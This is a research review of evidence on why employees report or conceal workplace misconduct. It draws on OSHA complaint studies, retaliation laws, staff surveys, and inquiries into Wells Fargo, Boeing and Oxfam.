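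If they are right, a rising substantiation rate can be a bad sign. Suppose frightened employees at one firm file 100 complaints and investigators uphold 27, while less frightened employees at a similar firm file 150 and investigators uphold 36. The second firm has a lower substantiation rate, 24% against 27%, but has learned of nine more true cases. This also reconciles the harassment study with the one on safety complaints, since the number of confirmed violations can rise while the share of complaints confirmed falls.

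### Safety complaints under the threat of deportation

In July 2005, immigration agents pretending to be OSHA officials told mostly Hispanic construction workers at an Air Force base in Goldsboro, North Carolina, to attend a mandatory safety meeting the next day. When the workers arrived, the agents arrested those without legal status. *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations* (Grittner and Johnson, 2020) shows that complaints to OSHA then dropped substantially at North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers and stayed almost flat at those with few.

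They tested the effect of deportation risk more broadly using Secure Communities, a programme that spread across American counties between 2008 and 2013. It required local agencies to share the fingerprints of people they arrested with the immigration authorities. OSHA had no part in the programme, but people who feared deportation for themselves or a relative had a new reason to avoid officials.

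Because counties joined at different times, Grittner and Johnson could compare complaints before and after a county joined, between industries with many and few Hispanic workers, and between counties that had and hadn't yet joined. They studied agriculture, construction and manufacturing from 2003 to 2016, and measured complaints and serious injuries by the number of inspections that followed each.

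| Comparison | Complaints | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Top fifth by Hispanic share against the rest, all but the smallest local industries | 9% fewer | 4% more |
| The same, local industries with at least 500 workers | 14% fewer | 7% more |
| Entirely Hispanic against no Hispanic workers, all but the smallest local industries | 18% fewer | 16% more |
| The same, local industries with at least 500 workers | 32% fewer | 30% more |

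The last two rows are extrapolations, since no local industry had an entirely Hispanic workforce. In the top fifth, the average Hispanic share was about a third. Grittner and Johnson think the larger industries give more accurate estimates because survey data on the workforce are less reliable for small ones.

Complaints at these workplaces fell while injuries rose, so a regulator who judged safety by complaints would have concluded that conditions were improving. Across all workplaces, complaints were a better guide, because places with more complaints had generally had more injuries the year before. This relationship reversed as the Hispanic share of the workforce grew. The number of reports can therefore show where problems are on average but miss the places where people are most afraid.

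Grittner and Johnson argue that employers spent less on safety once they expected fewer complaints. Safety violations also rose at the affected workplaces, which supports their argument. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (2021), a later version of the paper, reaches the same conclusion. The effects on complaints and injuries disappeared where a union represented the workers, probably because unions let workers complain to OSHA anonymously.

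The main risk for this design is that something else may have affected industries with many Hispanic workers just as their counties joined the programme. This is a serious concern because the programme began during the Great Recession, although the results held after controlling for the recession's local severity. Injuries also fell by 5% to 8% in industries without Hispanic workers. Grittner and Johnson suspect that the programme eliminated some risky jobs, in which case it changed local economies as well as people's willingness to complain.

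### Laws against firing people who complain

American employment is "at-will" by default, meaning an employer can dismiss someone for any reason. From the 1970s, courts in more states recognised a "public policy exception", which came to forbid dismissing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Only California had the exception in 1970, but 15 states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990.

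Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, compared states that adopted the exception with states that hadn't yet. Adoption cut rates of workplace injury and illness by 11% to 13%, starting the following year. They estimate that the exception accounts for about 14% of the 41% fall in the American fatal injury rate between 1980 and 1994, or around six percentage points.

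Workers who can't be fired for claiming compensation should report more of their injuries, which would make the exception look less effective at reducing injuries than it was. The fall in recorded injuries is therefore unlikely to be due to workers hiding them.

It is less clear that whistleblowing caused the improvement, because the exception also protected compensation claims. Most employers' insurance premiums rise when injured workers file claims, so an employer who can no longer scare workers out of filing has a reason to prevent injuries even if nobody calls OSHA. The exception may also have made jobs more stable and so encouraged employers to invest in training.

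State statutes offer a partial check, because some protected whistleblowers and others protected compensation claims. The whistleblower statutes seemed to reduce injuries, but the estimates depended on how they were calculated. The compensation statutes had no visible effect. This slightly favours whistleblowing as the explanation, although most of these statutes were weaker than the courts' exception, which let workers sue for punitive damages. Statutes with larger penalties reduced injuries more.

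A legal ban on retaliation can offer workers little protection if it carries no penalties. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids retaliation against workers who complain to OSHA, but employers face no fine for breaking that rule. In a 1990 government report that Johnson and colleagues cite, fewer than 10% of OSHA inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear of retaliation.

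The public policy exception also reduced injuries much more at unionised employers, and less in states with "right-to-work" laws, which weaken unions. Unions tell workers about their rights and help them file claims, so a legal protection may be most useful to people who already have such help.

### Not knowing about the channel

Employees can also stay quiet because they don't know about a reporting channel. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied a case in which workers received new information but no money or legal protection. OSHA issued press releases only about employers whose fines exceeded a cutoff, so a county could get a press release because a local employer's fine was just large enough.

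The study compares firms in the same industry and state, in counties with and without a press release. It covers 554 releases between 2003 and 2023 and uses a file of more than a million tips, including those that never led to an inspection. A release increased tips at nearby firms by about 15%, or 0.72 extra tips per release over six months (about 400 across all releases). The effect disappeared after six months.

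Much of the rise in tips seems to have occurred because the releases informed workers. The effect was concentrated in releases that mentioned OSHA's whistleblower programme, and tips increased only on subjects related to the violation in the release. Releases that no news outlet covered had no significant effect. Releases about cases that began with a whistleblower had a stronger effect, probably because they showed workers that OSHA acts on tips.

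But the effect was also concentrated in states with high union membership. If unions reduce the fear of retaliation, as Heese and Leonelli assume, then telling people about a channel does little where they are too frightened to use it. This is only suggestive, because states with strong unions differ from others in many ways, but it fits with the larger effect of the public policy exception at unionised employers. Unemployment benefits, by contrast, had the largest effect at firms where retaliation seemed more likely, perhaps because frightened workers can rely on benefits without anyone's help.

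The extra tips led to about 172 more inspections, 845 more violations and $1.89 million in additional fines. Heese and Leonelli also credit the releases with preventing 144 injuries, but they miscalculated. The 0.48% fall in the injury rate that they use would prevent one or two injuries, and preventing 144 would take a fall of 48%.

The main risk in the comparison is that counties with larger fines may also have had more serious safety problems, and so more to complain about. Heese and Leonelli found no difference in trends before the releases, and a test that relied more closely on the cutoff gave similar results. A release may also have frightened nearby employers into fixing hazards, which would have reduced tips and made the 15% an underestimate.

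Sussek studied fear more directly, using Pride Month, the annual celebration of LGBTQ+ people in June. Employers are unlikely to change how safe their machinery is for a single month, so a change in complaints should mostly reflect a change in willingness to report. Safety complaints rose in June in counties where federal discrimination law did not explicitly protect LGBTQ+ employees, compared with counties where it did. Sussek controlled for temperature and the number of construction workers, because outdoor work also increases in summer.

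The complaints data don't identify who complained, so Sussek also ran a survey and randomly assigned people to answer in April or June. LGBTQ+ respondents were more willing to report misconduct in June, relative to others, and less worried about retaliation and their reputation. These were only stated intentions, but together with the complaints they suggest that public support can make reporting seem less risky even when the law stays the same.

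### What whistleblowers lose

All these studies assume that reporting is costly. In *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos measured this cost for up to 1,168 people who sued under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets private individuals sue firms for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered.

According to the employees' lawsuits, firms typically ignored the problem they raised. Firms tried to cover it up in 10% of cases and opened an internal investigation in only 6%. They fired the whistleblower in more than a third of cases, and employees also alleged harassment (16%), threats (10%) and demotions (6%). Only 21% of cases involved no retaliation. These are one side's allegations, and they exclude employees whose employers fixed the problem before a lawsuit, so the percentages don't measure how likely retaliation is after an ordinary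 internal report.

Dey and colleagues could follow the careers of 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, these whistleblowers found a new job within about a year.

| Outcome | Next job | Most recent job, about eight years later on average |
|---|---|---|
| As good as the old job or better | 52% | 58% |
| In another state | 16% | 24% |
| In another industry | 35% | 42% |

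Only 10% went straight to a worse job, and 21% became self-employed. These outcomes are better than the ruined careers usually described, but people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep an online profile.

The financial comparison uses public records and matches each whistleblower with someone who held a similar position at the same firm. Whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower one, five and ten years after the lawsuit, a loss of $5,500 to $6,500 a year. They were also more likely to face court judgments and liens in the short term, but no more likely to go bankrupt. Nearly all of the financial cost fell on rank-and-file employees, while middle and senior managers lost little. Dey and colleagues found no meaningful social harm in records of divorces, legal trouble and traffic violations, though these records would not show lost friendships at work.

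The income figures are rough because they use the median income of the neighbourhood where each person lived. A whistleblower who loses half her salary but does not move would show no loss. The true loss of income could therefore be considerably larger, especially in the first year.

Whistleblowers in these cases could expect a reward of about $140,000. At the income implied by these figures, about $75,000, a year without pay followed by nine years of losing $6,000 a year would cost $129,000. On average, the reward roughly covers the loss. But whistleblowers whose cases fail receive no such reward, and neither do employees who report only through the company's hotline.

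### From regulators to internal channels

Nearly all of this evidence concerns complaints to regulators, so applying it to internal channels is an inference. It seems reasonable that a worker afraid to call OSHA would also be afraid to call the company hotline, since her employer could fire her either way. But workers can also switch from one channel to the other. Suppose 60 workers report a hazard to their managers and 20 report it to OSHA. After benefits rise, 50 go to their managers and 30 to OSHA. Complaints to OSHA have risen by half, but the same number of people are reporting.

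In about 64% of the harassment charges, the worker alleged retaliation, which usually means that she had already complained to somebody at work, either informally or through human resources. The link between unemployment and the strength of charges was slightly larger in this group. But the data include only workers who eventually went to the EEOC, not those who complained internally and then gave up.

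Fear of retaliation could deter internal reports either more or less than it deters EEOC charges. Many hotlines accept anonymous reports, whereas the EEOC tells the employer about a charge within ten days, which makes it hard for the worker to stay anonymous. But hotline reports go to people who work for the same executives as the culprit. Unemployment benefits of $535 a week also replace a large part of a shop assistant's wages but very little of an executive's salary, so we can learn little from changes in these benefits about how senior staff would behave.

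NAVEX's hotline records may allow a direct test, since they cover the period of North Carolina's benefit cut in July 2013. If they show where each reporter worked, a researcher with access could check whether reports from North Carolina workplaces fell that summer compared with reports from the same companies' sites in other states.

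## Employee surveys on reporting, silence and retaliation

Researchers can use surveys to reach people who see misconduct and tell nobody, and to ask them why. Hotline records and complaints to regulators don't include these people.

### How many employees see misconduct and report it

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative (ECI), an American membership organisation for compliance professionals, has studied workplace conduct since 1994. Its *The Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) surveyed 75,495 employees in 42 countries through an online panel. In the median country, 65% had seen at least one of 26 listed kinds of misconduct in the past year. Of these, 72% had reported it, and 46% of those who reported it said they suffered retaliation.

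These are medians across countries, so multiplying them gives only a rough estimate. Out of 100 employees, about 65 see misconduct. Of those, about 47 report it and 18 stay silent. About 22 of the 47 who report it feel punished for doing so.

A survey like this counts people instead of incidents, so it doesn't give the share of incidents reported, which hotline records also lack. If ten people see the same theft and one reports it, only 10% of the witnesses have reported it, yet the company knows about the theft. On the other hand, ECI groups all 26 kinds of misconduct together, so someone who saw five and reported one seems to count as a reporter. The 72% also includes people who reported outside their organisation, according to Jaeger. The share of incidents that reach the company could therefore be higher or lower than 72%.

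Surveys with different questions find much less misconduct. The Institute of Business Ethics and the Compliance Institute surveyed over 12,000 employees in 16 countries, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024). Oelrich's *Intention without action?* (2021) asked 1,416 employees in China, Germany and Russia only about serious economic crime. In a 2010 survey, the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, asked them about illegal or wasteful activity. It reported the results in *Blowing the Whistle* (2011).

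| Survey | What it asked about | Share who had seen or suspected it |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | Any of 26 listed kinds of misconduct, past year | 65% |
| Institute of Business Ethics | Misconduct or illegal activity, past year | 25% |
| Oelrich | Significant crime such as fraud at their current company, ever | Nearly 20% |
| MSPB, 2010 | Illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency, past year | 11% |

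The populations differ, but much of the spread probably comes from the wording. A list of 26 examples reminds people of small breaches they wouldn't otherwise call misconduct. A company that finds 65% with one questionnaire may be no worse than a company that finds 25% with another.

Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), based on 1.2 million responses from staff at 98 companies, estimates that half of witnesses don't report misconduct, compared with 28% in ECI's survey.

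### Federal employees since 1980

MSPB has asked federal staff about whistleblowing for more than four decades. Its 1992 and 2010 surveys, with 13,432 and 42,020 responses, used many of the same questions.

| | 1992 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Saw illegal or wasteful activity in the past year | 17.7% | 11.1% |
| Witnesses who did not report it | 39.8% | 35.0% |
| Reporters whose identity became known | 53.1% | 42.5% |
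| Known reporters who said they suffered or faced threats of reprisal | 36.9% | 36.2% |

"Reporting" here includes telling friends, relatives and co-workers as well as officials. In 2010, 33% of witnesses told their immediate supervisor, 20% a higher supervisor, 5% an inspector general and 0.6% the news media. Witnesses could choose several answers, so the share who told somebody with the power to act is between a third and two-thirds.

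Reporters whose identity was known were about as likely to describe reprisals in 2010 as in 1992, but a smaller share of reporters were identified. If managers can punish only the people they have identified, about 20% of all reporters suffered reprisals or threats of reprisal in 1992, compared with 15% in 2010. Better anonymity would account for nearly all of that drop.

The rate of retaliation depends heavily on the denominator. About 400 people in the 2010 survey said they had experienced reprisal or threats, which is 1% of respondents but over a third of those known to have reported misconduct. An agency head could truthfully announce that 99% of surveyed staff had reported no reprisal, but an employee afraid to come forward could not learn from that figure how often people who report misconduct face reprisal.

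Federal whistleblowers seem to have had an easier time in 1980 than in 1992 or 2010. In 1980, 55% of those known to have reported wrongdoing believed that nothing had happened to them as a result, according to MSPB's *Blowing the Whistle in the Federal Government* (1984). The figure was 37% in 1992 and 44% in 2010.

For later years, MSPB's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) reports that 8.1% of staff in 2010, 14.3% in 2016 and 6.5% in 2021 had experienced or observed retaliation against a whistleblower in the previous two years. These figures count bystanders and are based on everyone who felt able to judge, so they aren't comparable with the 36% for known reporters.

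The fall by 2021 may not mean that managers had improved, because many staff were working from home during the pandemic and had fewer chances to see how managers treated their colleagues. The response rate had also dropped, from 58% in 2010 to 33% in 2021. MSPB has since revised the 2021 data but won't update the report, according to its *Notice Regarding* (2025), so the 6.5% figure may be slightly off.

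Complaints to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates prohibited treatment of federal staff, rose and fell with the survey results. The Office received 2,431 complaints in fiscal 2010, 4,111 in 2016 and 2,829 in 2020. These figures are only a partial check on the surveys because they cover discrimination and favouritism as well as retaliation.

Federal employees' confidence in reporting wrongdoing now appears to be low. *Federal government employees are not ok* (Moynihan, 2026) describes a survey by the nonprofit Partnership for Public Service in which only one in four believed they could do so without retribution. In 2010, 42% told MSPB they could disclose wrongdoing without worrying that it would make their lives harder. The two surveys' questions differ too much to measure the decline.

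### Fear and futility

The two main explanations for silence are fear of retaliation and the belief that reporting will change nothing (futility). In 2010 MSPB asked all its respondents which concerns would have at least some effect on their decision to report.

| Concern | Share of staff |
|---|---|
| Whether they had sufficient proof | 74% |
| Nothing would be done | 54% |
| Nothing could be done | 41% |
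| Damage to relations with co-workers | 41% |
| Suspension, demotion or dismissal | 37% |
| A worse performance appraisal | 36% |
| Not knowing whom to tell | 33% |

MSPB concludes that the belief that nothing would be done matters more than fear, but part of the difference arises because the questionnaire splits fear into many items. If 41% worry about co-workers and 37% about dismissal or demotion, the share who worry about at least one could be anywhere from 41% to 78%. Fear as a whole might therefore be more common than the belief that nothing would be done.

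Another question in the same survey allows a fairer comparison of the two. When asked what would matter in deciding whether to report, 90% of staff chose having the problem corrected and 62% chose protection from reprisal. But 80% wanted confidentiality, and fear of punishment is an obvious reason to want it.

The most common concern was a lack of proof, ahead of fear and futility. Federal law protects employees whose suspicions are reasonable even if they turn out to be wrong, so managers could reduce this worry by telling staff they don't need to prove a case before raising it.

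MSPB's respondents were mostly imagining a future decision. According to Outten & Golden, a law firm with a whistleblower practice, 59% of people who told Ethisphere they would not report misconduct gave fear of retaliation as a reason. Miceli, Near and Dworkin put more weight on futility in *A Word to the Wise*. Drawing on earlier research, they argue that many witnesses stay silent because they think, often correctly, that nothing can or will be done.

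Miceli and colleagues also argue that threats fail to discourage many whistleblowers and push some of them towards the media. This is a reason for managers not to make threats, but the cases of people who reported despite a threat don't show how many others gave up. The studies of unemployment benefits and deportation found that workers complained less when retaliation would harm them more.

Fear of retaliation and a sense of futility also reinforce each other, which makes it hard to say which matters more. Suppose a clerk would give up $10,000 to see a theft stopped, but thinks there is only a 20% chance that managers will act on her report. Reporting is then worth $2,000 to her. If she also sees a 5% chance of losing her job, which would cost her $60,000, her expected loss is $3,000 and she stays silent. She would report if the chance of action rose to 40% or the risk of dismissal fell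 to 2%, so she could honestly give either fear or futility as her reason for staying silent.

In surveys, people who expect punishment for reporting misconduct often seem to expect inaction too. Oelrich measured fear with three questions, about consequences at work, confidentiality and whether anyone would investigate thoroughly. The third is closer to a measure of futility than of fear, but the answers were similar enough for Oelrich to combine all three into one reliable scale.

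### How people come to expect punishment

Employees can hold these beliefs without having seen anyone punished. Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in 2000 that managers who dislike bad news create a "climate of silence". Such managers make decisions centrally and seldom ask for criticism, and staff conclude from this and from talking to one another that speaking up is pointless or dangerous. James Detert and Amy Edmondson published work in 2011 on the unwritten rules that people apply to themselves, such as never embarrassing the boss in public, never going over the boss's head and never raising a problem without solid data. People may bring such rules from earlier jobs or from school, so they can stay silent under a new manager who did nothing to cause it.

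A company with no recent retaliation can still have employees who fear it. In MSPB's 2010 survey of federal employees, 63% agreed that their agency actively encouraged them to report wrongdoing, but only 22% expected praise for reporting it. Among employees who said their agency had taught them their rights, 74% thought the protections against reprisal were adequate, compared with 14% of those who said it hadn't. Training may build trust, but employees who already trust their agency may also be more likely to say it taught them their rights.

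### Saying one would report and doing it

Most whistleblowing studies measure whether people say they would report misconduct. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches* (Nicholls, Fairs and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 studies of the intention to report. More than half used invented scenarios, and only 14% covered past events.

Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005), in *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, tested whether intentions to report misconduct are a good guide to actual reporting. Their meta-analysis pooled 193 correlations from earlier studies, covering 26 samples and 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the workplace and the offence were more strongly linked to the intention to report than to actual reporting. Studies of intentions may therefore exaggerate how well these characteristics predict who will speak up.

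Their analysis also suggests that the circumstances around a report best predict retaliation. If so, a company trying to prevent retaliation should look for risky departments more than risky types of employee. The federal data fit this, since the share of staff who perceived any prohibited personnel practice in 2021 ranged from 16% in one agency to 36% in another.

The 2005 analysis pooled studies with different designs, and for several factors it had data only on intentions or only on behaviour. Oelrich compared intentions with behaviour in a single questionnaire. Employees who had suspected a serious crime at their company said whether they had reported it, and everyone else said whether they would report one. In the main comparison, fear had four times as much weight in real decisions as in hypothetical ones.

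That difference may come largely from the scoring. Real decisions were scored as either 1 or 5, while imagined ones could fall anywhere from 1 to 5, and the wider spread in the real scores makes the effect look larger. When Oelrich limited the imagined decisions to people who said they were "very likely" or "very unlikely" to report, the two effects were nearly equal.

The results for real decisions are more useful. Each extra point on the five-point fear scale went with about one-third lower odds of reporting, for example a 40% chance instead of 50%. Each additional compliance measure, such as a code of conduct or training, went with roughly double the odds of reporting. But these answers depend on memory, and people who stayed silent may later exaggerate the danger to justify their silence.

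Seniority doesn't seem to make people much more willing to speak up. Oelrich found no clear effect of rank or length of service. In EY's *Global Integrity Report*, 43% of board members had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the past two years, compared with 19% of employees. Both figures are shares of everyone surveyed, not just those who had a concern, so the gap may arise because board members learn about more misconduct.

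### Why retaliation claims can rise as a workplace gets safer

Only people who report can suffer retaliation for it, so a better speak-up culture can make the retaliation figures worse. Suppose 100 employees of a company witness misconduct, half of them under decent managers and half under vindictive ones. At first 40 people report, all under decent managers, and 10% of them suffer retaliation. Nobody reports under the vindictive managers, who would retaliate against 60% of those who did.

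A new chief executive then halves both risks, and 30 people under the vindictive managers start to report.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports under decent managers | 40 | 40 |
| Retaliation there | 4 (10%) | 2 (5%) |
| Reports under vindictive managers | 0 | 30 |
| Retaliation there | None | 9 (30%) |
| Retaliation among all reporters | 10% | 16% |

Retaliation cases almost triple and the retaliation rate rises by more than half, although reporting has become safer for everyone.

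American survey results show the same combination of more reporting and more retaliation. In ECI's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 69% of US employees who saw misconduct reported it, a record at the time, and 44% of those who reported it said they faced retaliation, up from 22% in 2013. The retaliation rate may have risen because managers became more vindictive or because people with more to fear began to report, and the totals fit both explanations.

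ECI has also changed its surveys in ways that make trends harder to measure. It rewrote its questions about reporting and retaliation for the 2020 survey, and later expanded from 10 countries to 42. It calls the 65% of respondents who saw misconduct in 2023 an all-time high, compared with an earlier peak of 60%, but the added countries could account for the increase.

The 46% figure for perceived retaliation is also a share of people, not of reports, because ECI counts anyone who experienced it after some or all of their reports. The risk from a single report could be much lower. For example, if someone makes four reports in a year and each has a 14% chance of leading to retaliation, the chance of experiencing it at least once is 45%.

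Surveys also measure perceived rather than proven retaliation. In 2010, 64% of the federal employees who described reprisals or threats said colleagues or managers had shunned them, which doesn't by itself count as a "personnel action" under the federal whistleblower law. Others may have blamed their report for a poor appraisal they would have received anyway. Employers, in turn, tend to understate retaliation, so the true rate is probably between what employees perceive and what employers admit.

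Surveys of current staff also miss many of the worst cases, because people who have permanently lost their jobs usually don't receive the questionnaire. Even so, about 9% of the federal employees who described reprisals in 2010 said that their agency had fired them. MSPB found this odd, because a fired employee could appear in the sample only after getting the job back or finding another federal post.

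### Whether surveyed fear predicts misconduct found later

To test this, researchers would need to survey staff at many organisations and then follow those organisations for years, but ECI and MSPB ask the same people about their fears and about misconduct at the same time. ECI found that 84% of employees who felt pressure to break the rules had also seen misconduct. Combining its medians gives a figure of roughly 58% for everyone else. That is a strong association, but a cynical employee may report both more pressure and more misconduct, and we can't tell from either answer whether the misconduct ever came to light.

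None of these surveys or reviews shows that fear among employees predicts later discoveries of misconduct. In *What Happens After Whistleblowing?*, Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues (2025) found 34 studies of what happens after a report, 31 of them only from the whistleblower's perspective. They were not looking for studies that match staff surveys to later scandals, so such studies may exist.

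The closest evidence is indirect. The English hospital data linked perceived punishment only to the number of incident reports, and the deportation study inferred workers' fear from a policy change rather than measuring it directly.

Even a long follow-up could give the wrong answer if it relied on staff to reveal the misconduct. In the earlier example, firm B had twice as much misconduct as firm A but fewer than half as many reports, so fear among its staff would have seemed to predict less misconduct. A better test would use random audits, which find problems whether or not anyone speaks up.

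Federal agencies would suit such a test, because they have decades of survey data and inspectors general who could carry out the audits. But the government cancelled its main staff survey in 2025 and formally replaced it with separate agency surveys in November 2026, according to *OPM formally ends FEVS in favor of agency-specific surveys* (Wagner, 2026). Unless the agencies ask the same question about reprisals, researchers won't be able to compare levels of fear across agencies.

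## Inquiries into organisations whose reporting channels failed

Official inquiries can often show what happened to a report after somebody made it, because investigators can read emails and question the managers who received the report. Surveys and complaint records rarely show this. But boards and governments usually order an inquiry after a scandal or a disaster, so inquiries mostly cover channels that failed. Their findings can help explain how channels fail, but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

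The inquiries below covered a bank, an aircraft manufacturer, an aid charity, the English health service and a cryptocurrency exchange. The last three had some connection to a moral cause, which might have given people another reason to keep quiet about misconduct.

### Wells Fargo fired employees and kept its sales goals

The American bank Wells Fargo set sales goals for its branches so high that managers expected only half of its regions to meet them. Some employees met the goals by opening accounts that customers had not authorised. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned, traces warnings back to 2002, when internal investigators first noticed a rise in such cases.

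In August 2004 a manager on the investigations team wrote a report on the cause. The manager concluded that employees believed they couldn't meet their goals without cheating and feared losing their jobs if they missed them. The manager recommended that the bank consider reducing or dropping the goals, and pointed to two other banks that had fired far fewer people after changing their incentives. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and personnel staff in the retail bank, among others. The directors found no evidence that anyone escalated it. A memo sent that December to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran regional banking and later the whole retail bank, omitted the report's contents.

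The bank investigated individual allegations, including those that staff made through its hotline, EthicsLine, and fired employees who had broken the rules. In 2012, 1,142 people were dismissed or resigned over sales violations. The bank's auditors rated the controls "effective" because the bank was catching and firing offenders. The personnel department could not combine the cases in its own systems. The head of investigations circulated totals, but few people with any power asked why about a thousand employees a year were doing the same thing.

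In this case the number of allegations was a useful warning. It rose fairly steadily from 2007 to the end of 2013, while the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012. Customers can leave an account empty for many reasons, but the share doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, so its fall suggests that misconduct itself was increasing. A rising count on one subject within one company, with an independent measure to check it against, is much easier to interpret than a comparison between two companies' hotlines.

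The fall in allegations after 2013 is harder to interpret. The bank paused its own monitoring for violations from late 2013 into early 2014, which would have reduced the number of cases even if nobody's behaviour had changed. Conduct probably improved later, since customers were funding more than 95% of new accounts by 2016. But Tolstedt had already reassured the board's risk committee in April 2015 that EthicsLine allegations about sales quality had fallen by 10% in 2014, a year in which the bank fired 1,327 people for sales violations.

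The committee then asked for the total number of dismissals across the retail bank. The presentation it received in May 2015 mentioned 230. Directors learned the real figure, about 5,300 since 2011, from the bank's settlements with two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney in September 2016. The Los Angeles Times had reported on the problem almost three years earlier, in late 2013.

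It is less clear what happened to the people who called EthicsLine. The directors' law firm, Shearman & Sterling, had found no pattern of retaliation by April 2017, but its review was unfinished. It had approached 11 former employees, and only three agreed to talk. The bank's employment lawyers had also checked the files of 885 employees who had either given their names to EthicsLine and faced disciplinary action within a year, or told the media about retaliation. They flagged eight as raising concerns. Judging whether 885 is a high number would require knowing how often the bank disciplined similar employees who hadn't called.

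The directors were also investigating events in which they had played a part. According to a California State Assembly paper, the four who oversaw the inquiry included the chair of the risk committee. In their report they criticise the board, for example for not insisting on more detailed plans from management, but the report is still better evidence about the managers' failures than about the directors' own.

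Wells Fargo's employee surveys had produced positive headline results, which the report says contributed to the bank's failure to understand how widespread the problem was. Averages across a large bank can look good even when staff in some regions, such as Los Angeles and Arizona, are under extreme pressure.

### Boeing's staff preferred to tell their managers

Boeing launched an internal reporting channel called Speak Up in 2019, the same year as the second of two 737 MAX crashes. The crashes killed 346 people, and Congress later ordered an expert review of the company's safety culture. The FAA convened the review panel in March 2023. The panel held more than 250 interviews and published its findings in February 2024 in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*.

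Boeing's policy describes Speak Up as a preferred way to report, but employees preferred to tell their managers, and the panel's interviews revealed distrust of Speak Up's anonymity. Many employees didn't know which of the company's reporting systems to use, or when. Those who filed a report didn't consistently learn the outcome.

The panel could not verify that Boeing systematically recorded and resolved concerns that employees raised with their managers. Telling a manager may be enough to get a loose fitting tightened, but without such a system, people elsewhere in the company might never learn of a problem that several teams had noticed. Managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also have to investigate safety reports from within their own chain of command, which made some employees hesitate to report.

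The conflict is sharpest for "unit members", the more than 1,000 Boeing employees who inspect aircraft and approve designs on the FAA's behalf. When a unit member rejects a design, she is doing her job for the regulator but creating a problem for the company that pays her. Boeing had reorganised the unit to protect its members. The panel thought this had helped, but found that the company could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking that decides who is furloughed. Some members described changes in their managers' behaviour and new assignments they hadn't asked for.

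These are employees' accounts. The panel did not follow individual reports from beginning to end, and it was not asked to investigate particular accidents. In January 2024, a door panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Investigators wrote in a preliminary report that bolts had been missing after repairs at a Boeing factory, according to Fortune (2024). The panel's report cannot show whether a worker noticed the missing bolts and, if so, whether they told a manager or kept quiet.

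The panel recommended that Boeing document and track concerns that employees raise informally with their managers. This would make the company safer if someone acted on the records. Judging by the hotline benchmark, it would also raise the report count even if nothing else changed. A rise in Boeing's internal reports since 2024 is therefore weak evidence about its speak-up culture unless the company separates reports that employees file themselves from those that managers write up.

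The panel also recommended that a programme already run by Boeing, the machinists' union and the FAA in Washington state be extended to all of the company's sites. Like NASA's system for pilots, the programme is meant to encourage people to report safety problems without fear of punishment. According to the FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the agency agreed in September 2024 with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, 44 of which were addressed to Boeing alone, and was tracking each one.

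### Oxfam investigated its staff in Haiti but did not tell the full story

Oxfam GB, a British aid charity, had staff in Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. According to The Independent, the charity's Latin America and Caribbean region reported by email on 12 July 2011 that staff were using prostitutes in the charity's guest houses, harassing colleagues and committing fraud. One of the accused was the country director, the most senior person staff in Haiti could have complained to.

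Oxfam investigated, and its internal report found that seven employees had used prostitutes on its property, DW reports. Staff under investigation also intimidated a witness. The charity's director of operations in Haiti admitted paying for sex, and Oxfam offered to let him resign with a "phased and dignified exit" if he cooperated.

Oxfam reported the matter to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, but left out important details. The Commission contacted Oxfam in November 2017 after articles in The Times, according to Civil Society's *Charity Commission publishes highly critical report about culture and safeguarding at Oxfam*. The Commission opened a formal inquiry in February 2018. Oxfam then published its internal report in response to newspaper stories, almost seven years after the email.

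The Charity Commission's inquiry, published in June 2019, found that Oxfam's reports to donors and to the Commission had not been full and frank, and that a desire to protect its reputation and donor relationships had at times influenced what it disclosed. The inquiry did not accuse Oxfam of a cover-up. The charity also appeared to have treated senior staff more leniently than junior staff. Devex's *Oxfam safeguarding failings laid bare* adds that senior leaders had known of behavioural problems among some staff as early as June 2010. In 2011 the charity received emails alleging that a charity "boss" had abused two children, but it did not pass the emails to the police.

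The inquiry also criticised Oxfam's overall handling of the 2011 complaints. According to The Herald, the internal investigation focused on gathering enough evidence against the individuals involved. This approach can remove the culprits without explaining why so many people in one office felt free to behave that way. Wells Fargo made a similar mistake on a much larger scale.

Oxfam's safeguarding staff, who were supposed to protect people from abuse by the charity's workers and receive reports of it, later warned that they lacked resources. The Commission found that the charity had missed opportunities to act on their concerns, and that as late as 2017 it had not delivered the extra resources it had promised.

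A separate review, INEQE's *Oxfam GB Independent Safeguarding Review* (2018), examined how the charity had recorded other cases since 2011. Many entries in its register had no paperwork, and 18 case files did not appear in the register at all. The reviewers could not establish whether Oxfam had dealt with every case effectively or protected every potential victim. In 2015 the charity had sent the Commission a copy of the register, with headline information on 122 incidents over four years. Comparing that total with another charity's would mostly have shown differences in how the two kept records.

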